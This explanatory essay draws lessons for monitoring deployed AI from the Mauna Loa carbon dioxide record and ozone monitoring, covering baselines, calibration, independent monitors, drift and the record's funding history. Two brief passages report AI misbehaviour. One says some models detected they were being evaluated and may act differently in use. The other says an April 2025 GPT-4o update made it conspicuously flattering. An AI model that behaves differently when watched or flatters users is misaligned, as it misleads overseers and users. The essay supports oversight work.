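# How long-running independent monitoring catches unexpected changes: lessons from carbon dioxide and ozone for deployed AI

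## What is a baseline monitoring programme, and what counts as an unexpected change?

A baseline monitoring programme measures the same quantity in the same way for years or decades, so that people can learn what is normal and notice any departure from it. The best-known example is the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, which the chemist Charles David Keeling began in 1958. Other programmes follow the ozone layer, the industrial gases that destroy it, and the numbers of birds, bats and trees. Most of what these programmes record is routine, but they are valuable because they occasionally reveal a change that nobody was looking for or that somebody had a reason to hide.

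The same need has recently arisen for AI systems, because companies test a system before release and then keep changing it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 for federal staff and about 200 outside experts. They found wide agreement that somebody should monitor AI systems in use, but very little on methods or even vocabulary. Environmental scientists settled much of their vocabulary long ago, and most of it also applies to AI.

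### Baselines, units and noise

A *baseline* is the recorded normal level and variation of a quantity, against which people judge later change. For example, weighing yourself every morning for a year gives you a baseline for your weight, because it shows your usual weight and how much it varies, which a single weighing can't show.

According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, Keeling found his baseline as a young researcher studying carbon in river water, a project that also required him to measure carbon dioxide in air. Whenever he sampled far from forests and cities, he got almost the same value, about 310 parts per million. Earlier chemists, whose methods were less accurate, had not seen this constancy. Once he knew that the background was steady from place to place, the obvious next question was how steady it would stay over time.

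Carbon dioxide is measured in *parts per million* (ppm), the average number of carbon dioxide molecules in a million molecules of dry air. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the practice at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also measures at Mauna Loa. The operators first freeze water vapour out of the air because it would dilute the sample. If vapour made up 3% of the air, a reading of 413 ppm would fall to 400.6 ppm with no loss of carbon dioxide. Keeling's first reading was 313 ppm. The Scripps figure for May 2026, the month of the yearly peak, was 432.0 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026).

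The *Dobson unit* measures how much ozone lies overhead between the ground and space. If all of that ozone were compressed into a pure layer at 0 °C and sea-level pressure, each unit would equal 0.01 millimetres of thickness. NASA Earth Observatory gives the world average as roughly 300 units, a layer as thick as two stacked pennies, and the average inside the Antarctic ozone hole as about 100, the thickness of a dime. NASA uses a historical baseline to define the edge of the hole, setting it at 220 units because observers had recorded nothing lower over Antarctica before 1979.

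*Noise* is variation in a record other than the change someone is looking for, such as the extra kilogram on the scale after a large dinner. At Mauna Loa, warm afternoon winds carry up air that has lost some of its carbon dioxide to plants lower on the slope. Remote sites reduce such local effects, which is why NOAA puts its *Baseline Observatories* in places like the Arctic and Antarctic. What counts as noise depends on the question. The yearly rise and fall of carbon dioxide is noise to someone measuring the long-term increase, but Keeling later used it to show that the northern growing season had lengthened.

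### Calibration and quality flags

*Calibration* means checking an instrument or test against a known reference so that readings from different years can be compared. For example, you can check a bathroom scale by seeing whether a ten-kilogram dumbbell reads as ten. About every two weeks, the Mauna Loa operators run five gases of known composition through their analyser, and once an hour they run a reference gas to catch short-term drift. They also process two "target" gases of known composition as if they were unknown samples, and a wrong result means the calibration is off.

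Calibration errors can also be corrected years later, provided the programme has kept the analyser's raw output as well as the finished numbers. In 2020 NOAA staff discovered that they had assigned the wrong value to a gas cylinder used at Barrow, Alaska, in 2004. They corrected the value and recalculated about seven months of readings, according to the revision log in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Dry Air Mole Fractions from quasi-continuous measurements* (Thoning, Crotwell and Mund, 2024).

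A *quality flag* is a mark that software puts on a doubtful reading, usually keeping it out of the published results. Similarly, a household scale may set aside a weight ten kilograms below yesterday's because its designers assumed that someone else had stepped on. NOAA uses three kinds of flag. A rejection flag means that something went wrong with the sample or the instrument. A selection flag means that the reading is probably valid but does not represent the background air. The third kind only adds information.

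NOAA's selection rules flag an hour if its five-minute averages scatter by more than 0.30 ppm, if it falls in the period of upslope wind, or if it differs from the hour before by more than 0.25 ppm. In 2014, only 37.9% of hours had no flag. Tans and Thoning add two safeguards: "No data are thrown away", and the software removes the flag for a sudden jump if three unflagged hours in a row come just before or just after it, so that a real change in level can stay in the selected data. They still warn users that some flags will be wrong. Wrong flags became a serious problem over Antarctica, where automated checks marked genuinely low ozone readings as doubtful.

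### Detection and attribution

*Detection* is showing that something changed, and *attribution* is showing what caused it. Weighing a person regularly for a year can show that their recorded weight fell by five kilograms, but not whether the cause was diet, illness or a worn spring in the scale.

Climate scientists keep the two firmly apart. In the terms of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, researchers have detected a change when natural variation alone would be unlikely to produce it. Because the test is statistical, they will occasionally detect a change that did not happen. They can also miss a real one by choosing an insensitive measure. The report's example is average rainfall over the whole globe, which may hardly move if some latitudes get wetter while others dry out. (An average score over a large set of test questions for an AI system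 could conceal offsetting changes in just the same way.)

Attribution is harder because nobody can run a controlled experiment on the climate. Researchers instead show that the change fits the proposed cause and not the plausible alternatives.

The statistical significance of a surprising change is hard to judge from the same observations that drew attention to it. For example, people ask whether humans caused a drought because the drought was striking. The IPCC calls this selection bias. A programme that is still running can partly correct for it by using later readings, which did not prompt the question.

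### Testing once, checking a prediction, keeping watch

A *one-off test before release* shows how a product behaves at one moment, under conditions the testers control. Companies now routinely run these tests on AI systems. Rao and colleagues accept that such tests are valuable but list their limits: they leave out most of what real users do, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

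*Targeted monitoring* also continues over time, but its designers start with stated predictions and choose measurements that can decide between them. The term comes from ecology, where Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, contrast it with what they call surveillance. A standard example is the US programme that counts ducks and records related conditions to test rival theories about managing waterfowl against each other.

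In *open-ended monitoring*, which ecologists call surveillance, people record a quantity without knowing what the record will show. National breeding-bird surveys are an example. Nichols and Williams think this is a poor use of scarce money because the surveys often sample badly, have little statistical power, and trigger no particular action whatever trend they reveal. They add that neither kind of monitoring programme can be relied on to detect the unexpected.

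Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, reply that, despite this last point, the choice of design should depend on which is more likely to catch a surprise and how much catching it is worth. In their best example, officials in Tasmania drove the roads at night from 1975, counting mammals by spotlight, partly to keep an eye on threatened species. When a contagious facial cancer began killing Tasmanian devils, researchers used those counts to measure the collapse at once. Researchers who started a study after the outbreak would have struggled to find healthy populations for comparison.

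The evidence is more mixed than the Tasmanian story suggests. When a new disease struck bats in the eastern United States, property owners noticed first, and existing surveys then confirmed the scale of the deaths. Birdwatchers reported the decline of American grassland birds before surveys showed it. In both cases, open-ended monitoring confirmed a change that other people had already noticed. Targeted research can also produce unexpected findings. A study of forest cutting at Hubbard Brook, in New Hampshire, ended up linking sulphur dioxide emissions to sulphate in the rain. Wintle and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate a programme's power to test a hypothesis that does not yet exist.

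One view treats targeted and open-ended monitoring as the ends of a continuum. The Mauna Loa record is hard to place on that continuum because it has the narrow scope and high precision of targeted monitoring, but no result would complete it.

### Three ways for a change to be unexpected

Some changes, such as the devils' cancer, were not predicted by anyone. Wintle and colleagues reserve the term "genuine surprise" for cases where people know neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. They distinguish it from ordinary risk, where people know both, and from uncertainty where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

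Other changes are unexpected because the prediction was much too small or was for the wrong place. Chemists had warned since the 1970s that chlorine from industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, but they had not expected it to remove a large part of the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

A change can also be unexpected because people believed that rules had prevented it. After governments agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, people could easily have imagined that production would resume, but official reports gave them no reason to look for it.

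These cases require different things from a monitoring programme. To catch a change nobody predicted, it must measure many things or happen to measure the right one. If the change was predicted but its size was badly wrong, the programme needs measurements outside the range and region where theory predicts the change, and data flags that don't hide extreme values. Detecting a broken rule requires continuing to measure after the problem is officially solved.

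### What "independent" can mean

An *independent monitor* is a body that measures a system and publishes the results without needing approval from the people who make or regulate that system. There are several kinds of independence, and a programme can have one without the others.

Independence of instruments is the easiest kind to demonstrate. The Scripps and NOAA programmes measure the same air on Mauna Loa with different analysers, different rules for selecting background air and separate calibration scales. Their monthly averages from 1974 to 2019 differ by 0.07 ppm on average, and a mistake would go unnoticed only if both programmes made it. The programmes took time to separate completely, though. Scripps ran the world's reference laboratory for carbon dioxide until 1995, and NOAA's readings from before about 1980 remain on a scale that Scripps developed.

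Independence of access means that nobody can shut the monitor out. The two programmes share a weakness here because both use one observatory at the end of one road. When Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022, lava buried more than a mile of that road and interrupted both records until the teams set up on a neighbouring volcano. An outside monitor of AI is in a worse position because it usually reaches the system through an account that the company can close, and it has no other way to reach it.

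Keeling's programme relied on funding from US federal agencies and stopped for a time in 1964, when Congress cut budgets. These agencies had no obvious stake in the readings, unlike a company that funds monitoring of itself, but losing their funding could still end the record.

A monitoring programme has independence of publication if it is free to release unwelcome results. NOAA puts its carbon dioxide data online for anyone to use. Much of the information about how AI systems perform in use belongs to the companies that run them. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust organisations to monitor their own compliance.

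### What a hosted AI model consists of

A *hosted model* is an AI model that runs on a provider's computers and that people reach over the internet. They reach it through an *endpoint*, the named address to which an app or program sends its requests. The name suggests a single thing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what may actually stand behind it:

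- the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced
- system prompts, which are written instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's words
- retrieval software that finds documents and adds them to the request, and tools such as web search
- classifiers and filters that block some requests or replies
- settings that control, for example, how much chance enters into the choice of each word
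- the hardware, the software that runs the model on it, and the routing that decides which machine answers

The *product layer* consists of the instructions, default settings, memory handling and tools placed between a model and its users. Someone using a chat app gets all of it, but a programmer who queries the endpoint directly may bypass much of it, so the two can have different experiences of what is nominally the same model.

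Providers update these parts on separate schedules to fix faults, improve safety or manage demand, often without changing the name. They may try a change on some users first, or serve different regions differently. Two people who use the same name on the same afternoon can therefore reach different systems, even when the provider is acting in good faith. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering and withdrew it within four days, keeping the name GPT-4o throughout.

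Conventional software has largely solved this problem with version numbers. An engineer who reads that version 1.4.2 of a program has a flaw can check whether she is running that version. Some AI providers approximate this with dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They also offer a general name, gpt-4o, which they can switch to a newer version whenever they choose. Ristea and Mavroudis object that a dated name does not guarantee that everything behind it stays the same, and that outsiders have no way to check.

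### Behaviour drift and capability drift

*Behaviour drift* is a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds to the same inputs. It differs from what engineers call data drift, where the system stays the same but people start asking it different things. To hold the inputs constant, a monitor can use a *fixed panel*, a set of questions or tasks put to the system repeatedly without changes. One changed answer proves little, because replies vary by chance. The monitor has to show that the overall distribution of answers has shifted by more than it normally does.

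*Capability drift* is a change over time in what a deployed system, or the best available system, is able to do. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. If a model begins to decline requests for a certain kind of computer code, its behaviour has changed, but it may be as able to write that code as before. The best available capability can also jump when a company releases a new model, even if no existing system changes.

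Measuring either kind requires an earlier record, which is often missing for AI. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how large a deviation should prompt a review. They also reported a shortage of reliable reference answers, which serve the same purpose in AI monitoring as standard gases do in measuring carbon dioxide. Climate scientists could measure air from before 1958 in bubbles trapped in polar ice, but once a provider has replaced a hosted model, outsiders have only the answers that someone saved.

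## How did measurements at Mauna Loa show that carbon dioxide was rising?

Chemists had been measuring carbon dioxide in air since the nineteenth century, but in the mid-1950s nobody could tell from their results whether the amount was rising. People were burning ever more coal and oil, and a few scientists had argued that carbon dioxide would build up and warm the climate. But published readings ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator, with no clear trend over time.

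### The Scandinavian network

After a 1954 conference in Stockholm, research institutions set up 15 stations across Scandinavia to measure carbon dioxide regularly. The readings varied widely from place to place and from day to day, because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change them, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). One expert thought it "almost hopeless" to use such measurements to track the total amount in the atmosphere.

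Charles David Keeling attributed the variation in the Scandinavian measurements more to the chemists' methods than to the sheep. The chemists absorbed carbon dioxide in a barium hydroxide solution and took care to sample in open country. Keeling was sampling in California at about the same time, often in dense vegetation, where local influences should have been strongest. He later recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that his daytime results came close to the Scandinavian averages but varied far less.

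The Scandinavians had a theory that made their scatter look natural. Kurt Buch, the Finnish scientist who first directed the network, had concluded that each mass of air carried its own amount of carbon dioxide, from 150–230 ppm in the high Arctic to 320–370 ppm in the tropics. When the new stations produced a similar spread, it seemed to confirm Buch's view. (Flasks filled on Arctic ice floes in 1957 and 1958 held between 306.5 and 315.5 ppm.)

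The poor data also discouraged better measurements, because most of the scientists planning new ones thought that precise instruments would be a waste of money on something so variable. Keeling distrusted the variable readings, but he admitted that he had only "a few hints" from his own to go on. Walter Bischof began to correct the Scandinavian programme in 1959, when he took over the Swedish measurements, compared ground readings with samples from aircraft, and switched to a better instrument. The unreasonably low values then disappeared.

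### The manometer and the steady background

Keeling's first instrument was a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure, which he adapted from a design in a 1916 paper. He collected air in a glass flask and used liquid nitrogen to freeze out the carbon dioxide. He then measured the pressure of the separated gas with a column of mercury.

Pressure can be turned into a count of molecules. The amount of gas, *n*, in a container of volume *V* at temperature *T* and pressure *P* is very nearly *PV/RT*, where *R* is a known constant. Doing this once for the whole sample of dry air and once for the carbon dioxide alone gives the fraction wanted:

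carbon dioxide in ppm = 1,000,000 × *n*(carbon dioxide) / *n*(dry air)

The method requires accurate values for volume, temperature and pressure, but no other carbon dioxide measurement. NOAA still sets its scale this way. Tans and Thoning describe starting with about six litres of air and ending with a sample of about ten cubic centimetres, which they correct for the nitrous oxide that freezes out with the carbon dioxide.

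With this accuracy, Keeling found the steady background, which is 310 ppm in the Scripps account and about 315 ppm in his own history. In June 1955, his lowest reading in the forest at Yosemite was 316.2 ppm, and he measured 315.9 ppm on barren ground a few miles away. Even near plants, midday air mixed well enough to come close to the background.

The manometer took over an hour to measure each sample, too slow for a large programme. In early 1956 Keeling went to Washington to see Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau, and proposed a machine that would measure carbon dioxide continuously. He brought five days of nearly constant readings from 3,500 metres up in California's White Mountains. Wexler gave him 15 minutes and decided to back the idea with money he hoped to get from the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month international research effort due to begin in 1957.

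Mauna Loa suited carbon dioxide measurements because it is high, surrounded by ocean, and covered by miles of bare lava near the observatory. It was also practical because the Weather Bureau already had a hut near the summit and was planning a larger building where staff could live and tend complicated equipment.

### The infrared analyser and its reference gases

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so an instrument can estimate how much of the gas is in the air from how much of this light the air absorbs. Keeling chose an analyser that recorded its readings as a continuous line on a paper chart. Its manufacturer had designed it mainly for industrial users who did not need great accuracy. The manufacturer did not claim it was good enough for this task, and Keeling could not borrow one to test.

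An analyser of this kind only compares gases, so the carbon dioxide content of the reference gas has to be known. Keeling therefore measured a set of reference gases with the slow manometer and used the fast analyser to compare the air with them. Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, put the relative accuracy of his readings at about 0.3 ppm. The error in their absolute level was considerably larger, because he had made only a preliminary calibration. That mattered less for finding a trend, because if every reading is 2 ppm too high, the difference between one year and the next is still correct.

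A reference gas that changes is much more dangerous. If a cylinder slowly loses carbon dioxide while its label stays the same, outside air will seem to contain more and more carbon dioxide by comparison, and the operators will record a rise that is not happening.

To guard against drift in its reference gases, NOAA now keeps 15 primary cylinders and remeasures them with a manometer about every year and a half. It uses them sparingly, to calibrate secondary cylinders, which it then uses to calibrate the cylinders in everyday use. The mixture tends to drift at low pressure, so staff recall a working cylinder when about 20% of its air is left and measure it again. If it has drifted, they recalculate the readings made with it. Tans and Thoning say drift became much less of a problem when the laboratory replaced steel cylinders with aluminium ones.

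### Leaving out local air without losing the trend

Even on Mauna Loa, about half of the early charts showed some local disturbance. Keeling attributed it to volcanic vents, to fuel burning and farming on the island, and to air that had lost carbon dioxide to plants on its way up the slope. He averaged only the readings from periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly from the side and the carbon dioxide level stayed nearly constant for several hours.

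Scripps now applies a numerical version of this rule. According to Monroe, in *How are CO2 Data Processed?*, a baseline period must last at least five consecutive hours. Within each hour the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, must be below 0.15 ppm, and the hourly averages must agree to within 0.22 ppm. The NOAA rules described earlier differ in detail. NOAA flags more hours for upslope wind than for any other reason, 30.6% of all hours in 2014. Over the whole record, about nine hours a day pass the selection.

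Although the programme discards more than half its hourly readings, this selection can't create an arbitrary trend, because the rules mostly test whether the air is steady and hardly ever whether the level is plausible. A rise of 2.6 ppm a year is about 0.0003 ppm an hour, roughly a thousandth of NOAA's 0.25 ppm limit on hour-to-hour change. The filter would therefore let through a rise lasting a century, or a fall. By contrast, software that rejects unusually low readings can exclude a real decline, as the Antarctic ozone record would show.

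Scripps has one rule that depends on the carbon dioxide level. It drops steady afternoon periods if their readings are notably lower than those of other recent baseline periods, because plants may have lowered them. Since the comparison is with recent readings, the cutoff changes as the atmospheric level changes. The rule could make the averages slightly too high if it wrongly removed clean afternoon air, but only a steadily growing error could produce a false trend.

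Outsiders can also use NOAA's data to check whether the filter created the rise, by putting the rejected hours back and recalculating. The hourly file keeps the rejected readings, each with a letter for the rule it failed, and Tans and Thoning tell users to change the selection where they think it is wrong.

A steady local influence could still pass a test of steadiness, so the best protection is to measure somewhere else too. The climate website Skeptical Science explains that volcanic gas usually blows away from the observatory and is obvious in the readings when it doesn't. Stronger evidence comes from stations far from any Hawaiian volcano, which show the same rise. Keeling even got a useful record from a pier at La Jolla, California, where the wind often brought polluted air from Los Angeles, by keeping only the lowest reading of each week. From 1958 to 1962, these readings averaged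 0.42 ppm below the Mauna Loa trend, while samples from ships and aircraft had led him to expect a difference of 0.20 ppm.

### What appeared within two years

Scripps director Roger Revelle and other organisers expected the programme to supply a reliable baseline for comparison with measurements taken 10 or 20 years later, when the rise would be large enough to stand out. Nobody expected to measure the rise during the Geophysical Year.

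The first results were not encouraging either. The meteorologist Ben Harlin installed the analyser in March 1958, and by luck its first day's reading was within 1 ppm of the value Keeling had told him to expect. The readings climbed for two months, and then the power failed. When measurements resumed in July, the concentration was below its March value and still falling, and Keeling began to worry that it would prove "hopelessly erratic".

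In fact he was watching the seasons. The level rose again from November, peaked the following May and fell once more. These are the monthly averages at Mauna Loa that Keeling published in 1960, for the months with readings in both years:

| Month | 1958 (ppm) | 1959 (ppm) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 313.4 | 314.0 | +0.6 |
| April | 314.4 | 314.7 | +0.3 |
| May | 315.1 | 315.3 | +0.2 |
| July | 312.9 | 313.5 | +0.6 |
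| August | 312.3 | 311.9 | −0.4 |
| September | 311.6 | 311.1 | −0.5 |
| November | 310.6 | 311.8 | +1.2 |
| December | 311.6 | 312.5 | +0.9 |

Keeling attributed the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide to land plants in the northern hemisphere, which take up the gas as they grow in summer and return it to the air as they decay. The peak came just before trees in the temperate zone put out new leaves. The swing grew larger towards the north, and he found none in the south, where there is much less land. Plants also contain slightly less of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than air does, and in his Californian samples from 1955 and 1956, the carbon that came and went with the seasons had about the same proportion of it as land plants. He called the conclusion tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

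The yearly rise was harder to see than the seasonal cycle. Readings fell from one year to the next for two of the eight months in the table, and the average increase at Mauna Loa over the first two years was only about 0.4 ppm. The summary of the 1960 paper mentions an increase only in Antarctica. Flasks filled at the South Pole, where there was no seasonal cycle to obscure the trend, held 311.1 ppm in September 1957, 313.3 a year later and 314.0 the year after that. Keeling estimated a rise of about 1.3 ppm a year there and 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year over the northern Pacific. The Mauna Loa record was therefore not the clearest evidence for the rise at first, although its regular seasonal cycle soon made it possible to separate the yearly rise from the seasonal changes.

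One way to separate them is to fit a curve with a part for each. Keeling did this for his early readings from the American west coast, using the formula

*x(t)* = *a* + *bt* + *c*₁ sin 2π*t* + *c*₂ cos 2π*t* + *c*₃ sin 4π*t* + *c*₄ cos 4π*t*

Here *t* is the time in years. The sine and cosine terms repeat every year or half-year and cancel out over a full year, so *b* is the long-term rate of rise. For 1955 to 1962, *b* was about 0.7 ppm a year. For the longer Mauna Loa record, he replaced the straight line with a smooth curve so that the rate of rise could vary.

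Two years of data were enough to detect the rise, but not to measure its size accurately or explain it fully. If all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed in the air, the level would have risen by 1.4 ppm a year, very close to the 1.3 ppm observed at the South Pole. In 1960 Keeling warned against concluding from this that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing, because a small change in the seasonal exchange with plants could have distorted the figures. By early 1962 the longer record showed that only about half of the gas was staying in the air. Scripps Institution of Oceanography later found that a share of 57% fits the curve well.

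### What surveys a decade apart would have missed

Revelle had wanted large surveys of the air and ocean about every ten years, and he preferred ships and aircraft to a fixed station. He would not sign Keeling's travel orders for Mauna Loa until the aircraft sampling was under way, and Wexler finally sent Harlin to install the analyser.

His plan was reasonable. At 0.7 ppm a year, the level would rise by 7 ppm in a decade, which an accurate survey could detect. Wide sampling also answers questions that measurements from one mountain can't. Flask samples from aircraft, ships and ice floes showed how the seasonal swing varied with latitude.

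Two isolated surveys would have been very hard to interpret. At Mauna Loa the level fell by 4.5 ppm between May and November 1958, more than six years' worth of the long-term rise. A surveyor unaware of the seasonal cycle could have sampled in spring one decade and autumn the next, and missed most of the rise. Sampling in the same month would have helped, but anyone who compared September 1958 with September 1959 would have found a fall. If a second survey had found a higher level, critics could reasonably have asked whether the air had changed or only the reference gases.

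Scripps Institution of Oceanography makes the same point by imagining the modern curve with only one measurement every decade or two. People would wonder whether the later measurements were consistent with the earlier ones, and whether the rise was a random fluctuation. Keeling's son Ralph, who now directs the Scripps programme, compared such sparse sampling with the rare ship surveys of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. In a passage that appears in Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), he wrote that convincing evidence of rising carbon dioxide would have taken decades at that frequency.

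Infrequent measurements would also have hidden changes in how fast carbon dioxide was rising. The yearly average at Mauna Loa rose by 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, but the increase slowed in the mid-1960s and then sped up. Keeling (1976) found similar changes at the South Pole, so they were worldwide and not limited to Mauna Loa.

### Two programmes on one mountain

NOAA began its own measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974, and the two programmes have run side by side ever since, apart from interruptions. When officials wanted to hand the work to NOAA alone, Keeling argued that NOAA might run into problems one day and that the record was important enough to justify two sets of measurements at one site.

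The second programme can also reveal mistakes that calibration misses. A perfectly calibrated analyser will still give wrong readings if the pipe leading to it leaks. To look for such faults, NOAA staff collect air in flasks every week. They fill one set from the analyser's intake line and another with a battery-powered pump out on the lava, then send both to a laboratory in Colorado. Tans and Thoning report average differences from the analyser of 0.08 and 0.12 ppm. The comparison with Scripps is a more demanding test, though the average gap of 0.07 ppm mentioned earlier somewhat understates the disagreement between the two programmes, because high and low errors cancel in an average. NOAA claims an accuracy of about 0.2 ppm.

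These errors are too small to cast doubt on a rise of more than 100 ppm, but they matter when measuring smaller changes, such as the increase over a single year. In May 2026 NOAA's average was 0.3 ppm above Scripps's, but both programmes found an increase of 1.8 ppm over the previous May.

Overlap also lets a programme change its equipment without breaking the record. Keeling's original analyser stayed in service, with interruptions, until 2006. Before retiring it, Scripps ran it alongside its replacement for a year to compare their readings of the same air. Without the overlap, a jump in the record at the changeover might have come from either the atmosphere or the change of instrument. Scripps planned another year of overlap when it installed a newer type of analyser in December 2012.

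### The 2022 eruption and the level today

Eruptions interrupted the record in 1984 and again in November 2022. The 1984 eruption cut the observatory's power, and according to Big Island Video News (2022) there were no readings from 26 March to 29 April that year, after which staff brought in a generator.

In 2022 the scientists moved to Maunakea, a dormant volcano about 21 miles to the north that already had observatories. NOAA installed an air intake there on 8 December. Scripps installed its analyser on 14 December, 16 days after the eruption had interrupted the Scripps record. Monroe explained in *Update on CO2 readings commencing at Maunakea* that the analyser was nearly identical to the one on Mauna Loa and that Scripps processed its data with the same algorithms.

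The carbon dioxide level on a different mountain could easily have been slightly different, and people might then have mistaken the effect of the move for a change in the atmosphere. Scripps therefore kept the Maunakea analyser running when it resumed sampling on Mauna Loa on 9 March 2023. Big Island Video News' *Broken Record CO2 Rise Again Reported From Mauna Loa* (2023) gives averages for that May of 423.83 ppm on Maunakea and 423.78 ppm on Mauna Loa. One month can't rule out a difference in other seasons, so Scripps planned at least a full year of overlap.

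The first November average that Keeling published from Mauna Loa, for 1958, was 310.6 ppm. The daily average there for 19 November 2026 was 429.2 ppm, which ECOticias' *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026) puts 2.6 ppm above the level a year earlier. The monthly average for July 2026 was 429.12 ppm, up 1.25 ppm in a year, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2*.

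## Why is long-term monitoring hard to fund, and is it worth the money?

The carbon dioxide record has always been cheap by the standards of government science. It cost roughly $100,000 a year in the early 1960s, according to the American Institute of Physics, and officials later spent years arguing over barely $200,000. Even so, the money nearly ran out in 1958, 1963, 1981 and 2013, with smaller scares in between. Some of the people who wanted to stop paying were short-sighted or hostile, but they had a reasonable argument that a government that pays for every long record will end up paying for many that nobody uses.

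### How the record survived

Keeling began his measurements at Mauna Loa with temporary money from the International Geophysical Year. By November 1958, eight months after the first reading, so little was left that he would have had to stop before recording a full seasonal cycle. Hans Suess, a colleague who studied carbon-14, wrote to Roger Revelle that the programme should continue "under all circumstances". He asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 of Geophysical Year money meant for Suess's own research, and planned to ask the Atomic Energy Commission to fund his laboratory instead. Suess could offer this because agencies then largely let scientists spend their grants as they chose. Keeling later won support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's general funder of basic science.

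In 1963 Congress cut science budgets, and the Weather Bureau stopped paying for research that did not directly help forecasting. Keeling gave up his expensive monitoring in Antarctica, and the staff at Mauna Loa heard that their observatory would probably close.

The record has a gap in 1964, and sources explain it differently. The American Institute of Physics stresses that the analyser broke down that spring despite the staff's long hours. Scripps Institution of Oceanography describes a shutdown that followed Congress's budget cuts and would have been permanent if Keeling had not fought it. Both can be true, since a broken instrument is harder to repair when there is no money for a technician. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for hiring a full-time technician.

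In 1965, a panel of presidential science advisers recommended that the government monitor carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades". The recommendation secured the bare minimum of funding for a few years, but by 1970 severe cuts threatened the programme again. With help from the environmental movement, federal funding for monitoring climatic change doubled twice between 1971 and 1975, and NOAA took over the Mauna Loa observatory in 1973. NOAA paid for the observatory from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification" because it had no better place to put it.

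NSF kept giving Keeling grants, but its officials told him they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. In the 1970s he received a request to separate his basic research from the routine work so that another agency could take over the latter, but he never replied. In 1979 a reviewer grudgingly backed one of his proposals, but considered carbon dioxide monitoring expensive.

Keeling's measurements were most at risk in the early 1980s. Congress had given NOAA responsibility for a national climate programme in 1978, and officials at several agencies wanted NOAA to control all carbon dioxide measurements. NOAA's managers had grown tired of Keeling's demands. When NSF also decided to end its support, he seemed to have no sponsor left at the start of 1981. The director of Scripps appealed personally to Edward Frieman, the head of energy research at the Department of Energy, who agreed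 to pay.

Ronald Reagan became president that January, and the department's new leaders announced that they would end all its funding for carbon dioxide monitoring. In March, Albert Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing where Revelle and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider testified. The press coverage embarrassed the administration, and the monitoring survived, but the rest of the department's programme on greenhouse warming did not. According to Scripps, funding in these years came with "occasionally bizarre requirements", including a "mandated convergence" with NOAA and a quota of two new discoveries a year.

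By 2010 the programme was receiving about $700,000 a year from NSF and the Department of Energy. NSF then stopped paying, and Keeling's son Ralph cut staff and managed on about $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* (2013). His public appeal for donations in July 2013 raised about $20,000, enough to keep staff on the payroll through some lean months, according to Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* (2014). In September 2014 the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $500,000 over five years.

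### Why sponsors kept backing out

Research grants usually fund finite projects for a few years, so a monitoring programme, which has no natural end, must keep winning renewals. If a renewal falls due every three years and has a 90% chance of success, the chance of lasting 60 years without a refusal is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The Mauna Loa record continued after several refusals because somebody found other money each time.

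Politicians can also take a record's age as a reason to end it. In a 2017 interview that Revkin quotes in *A Vital Challenge*, the physicist William Happer said that when scientists ask Congress to support a record that began decades ago, the response is "Aren't you finished yet?" Happer disputes most warnings about global warming, but he wants such measurements to continue indefinitely.

Sponsors also wanted new discoveries, which monitoring produces, but not on a schedule. Keeling drew on almost four decades of data for his 1995 and 1996 papers, which reported an unexpectedly large uptake of carbon dioxide in the north and a longer growing season. A quota of two discoveries a year does not make such results come sooner, and it gives scientists a reason to present minor findings as discoveries. According to Scripps, Keeling found it easier to get favourable reviews from other scientists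 than to keep his funding as agencies changed their priorities.

Each agency could also hope that another would pay. In the late 1970s, NSF, NOAA, the Department of Energy and the US Geological Survey all funded carbon dioxide monitoring, but only one manager, David Slade at the Department of Energy, seemed eager to take the lead. The American Institute of Physics treats this divided funding as a weakness, because it led to many meetings and left Keeling dependent on reluctant contributions.

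Scripps draws nearly the opposite lesson. It points out that the worst threat came when the agencies coordinated their plans, and that a university programme can protect itself by drawing on several sponsors. What happened in 1981 supports this view, since the Department of Energy could step in only because NSF was not the sole possible funder. But having several possible sponsors helps only if one of them has money to spare. In 2013 the head of NOAA's monitoring division, Jim Butler, said that NOAA could not simply absorb Ralph Keeling's stations, because the point of having two networks was their independence. His division's budget had fallen by 12% since 2011, and NOAA had already closed ten monitoring sites. Keeling expected private donors to hesitate too, because they would want to see stable government support first.

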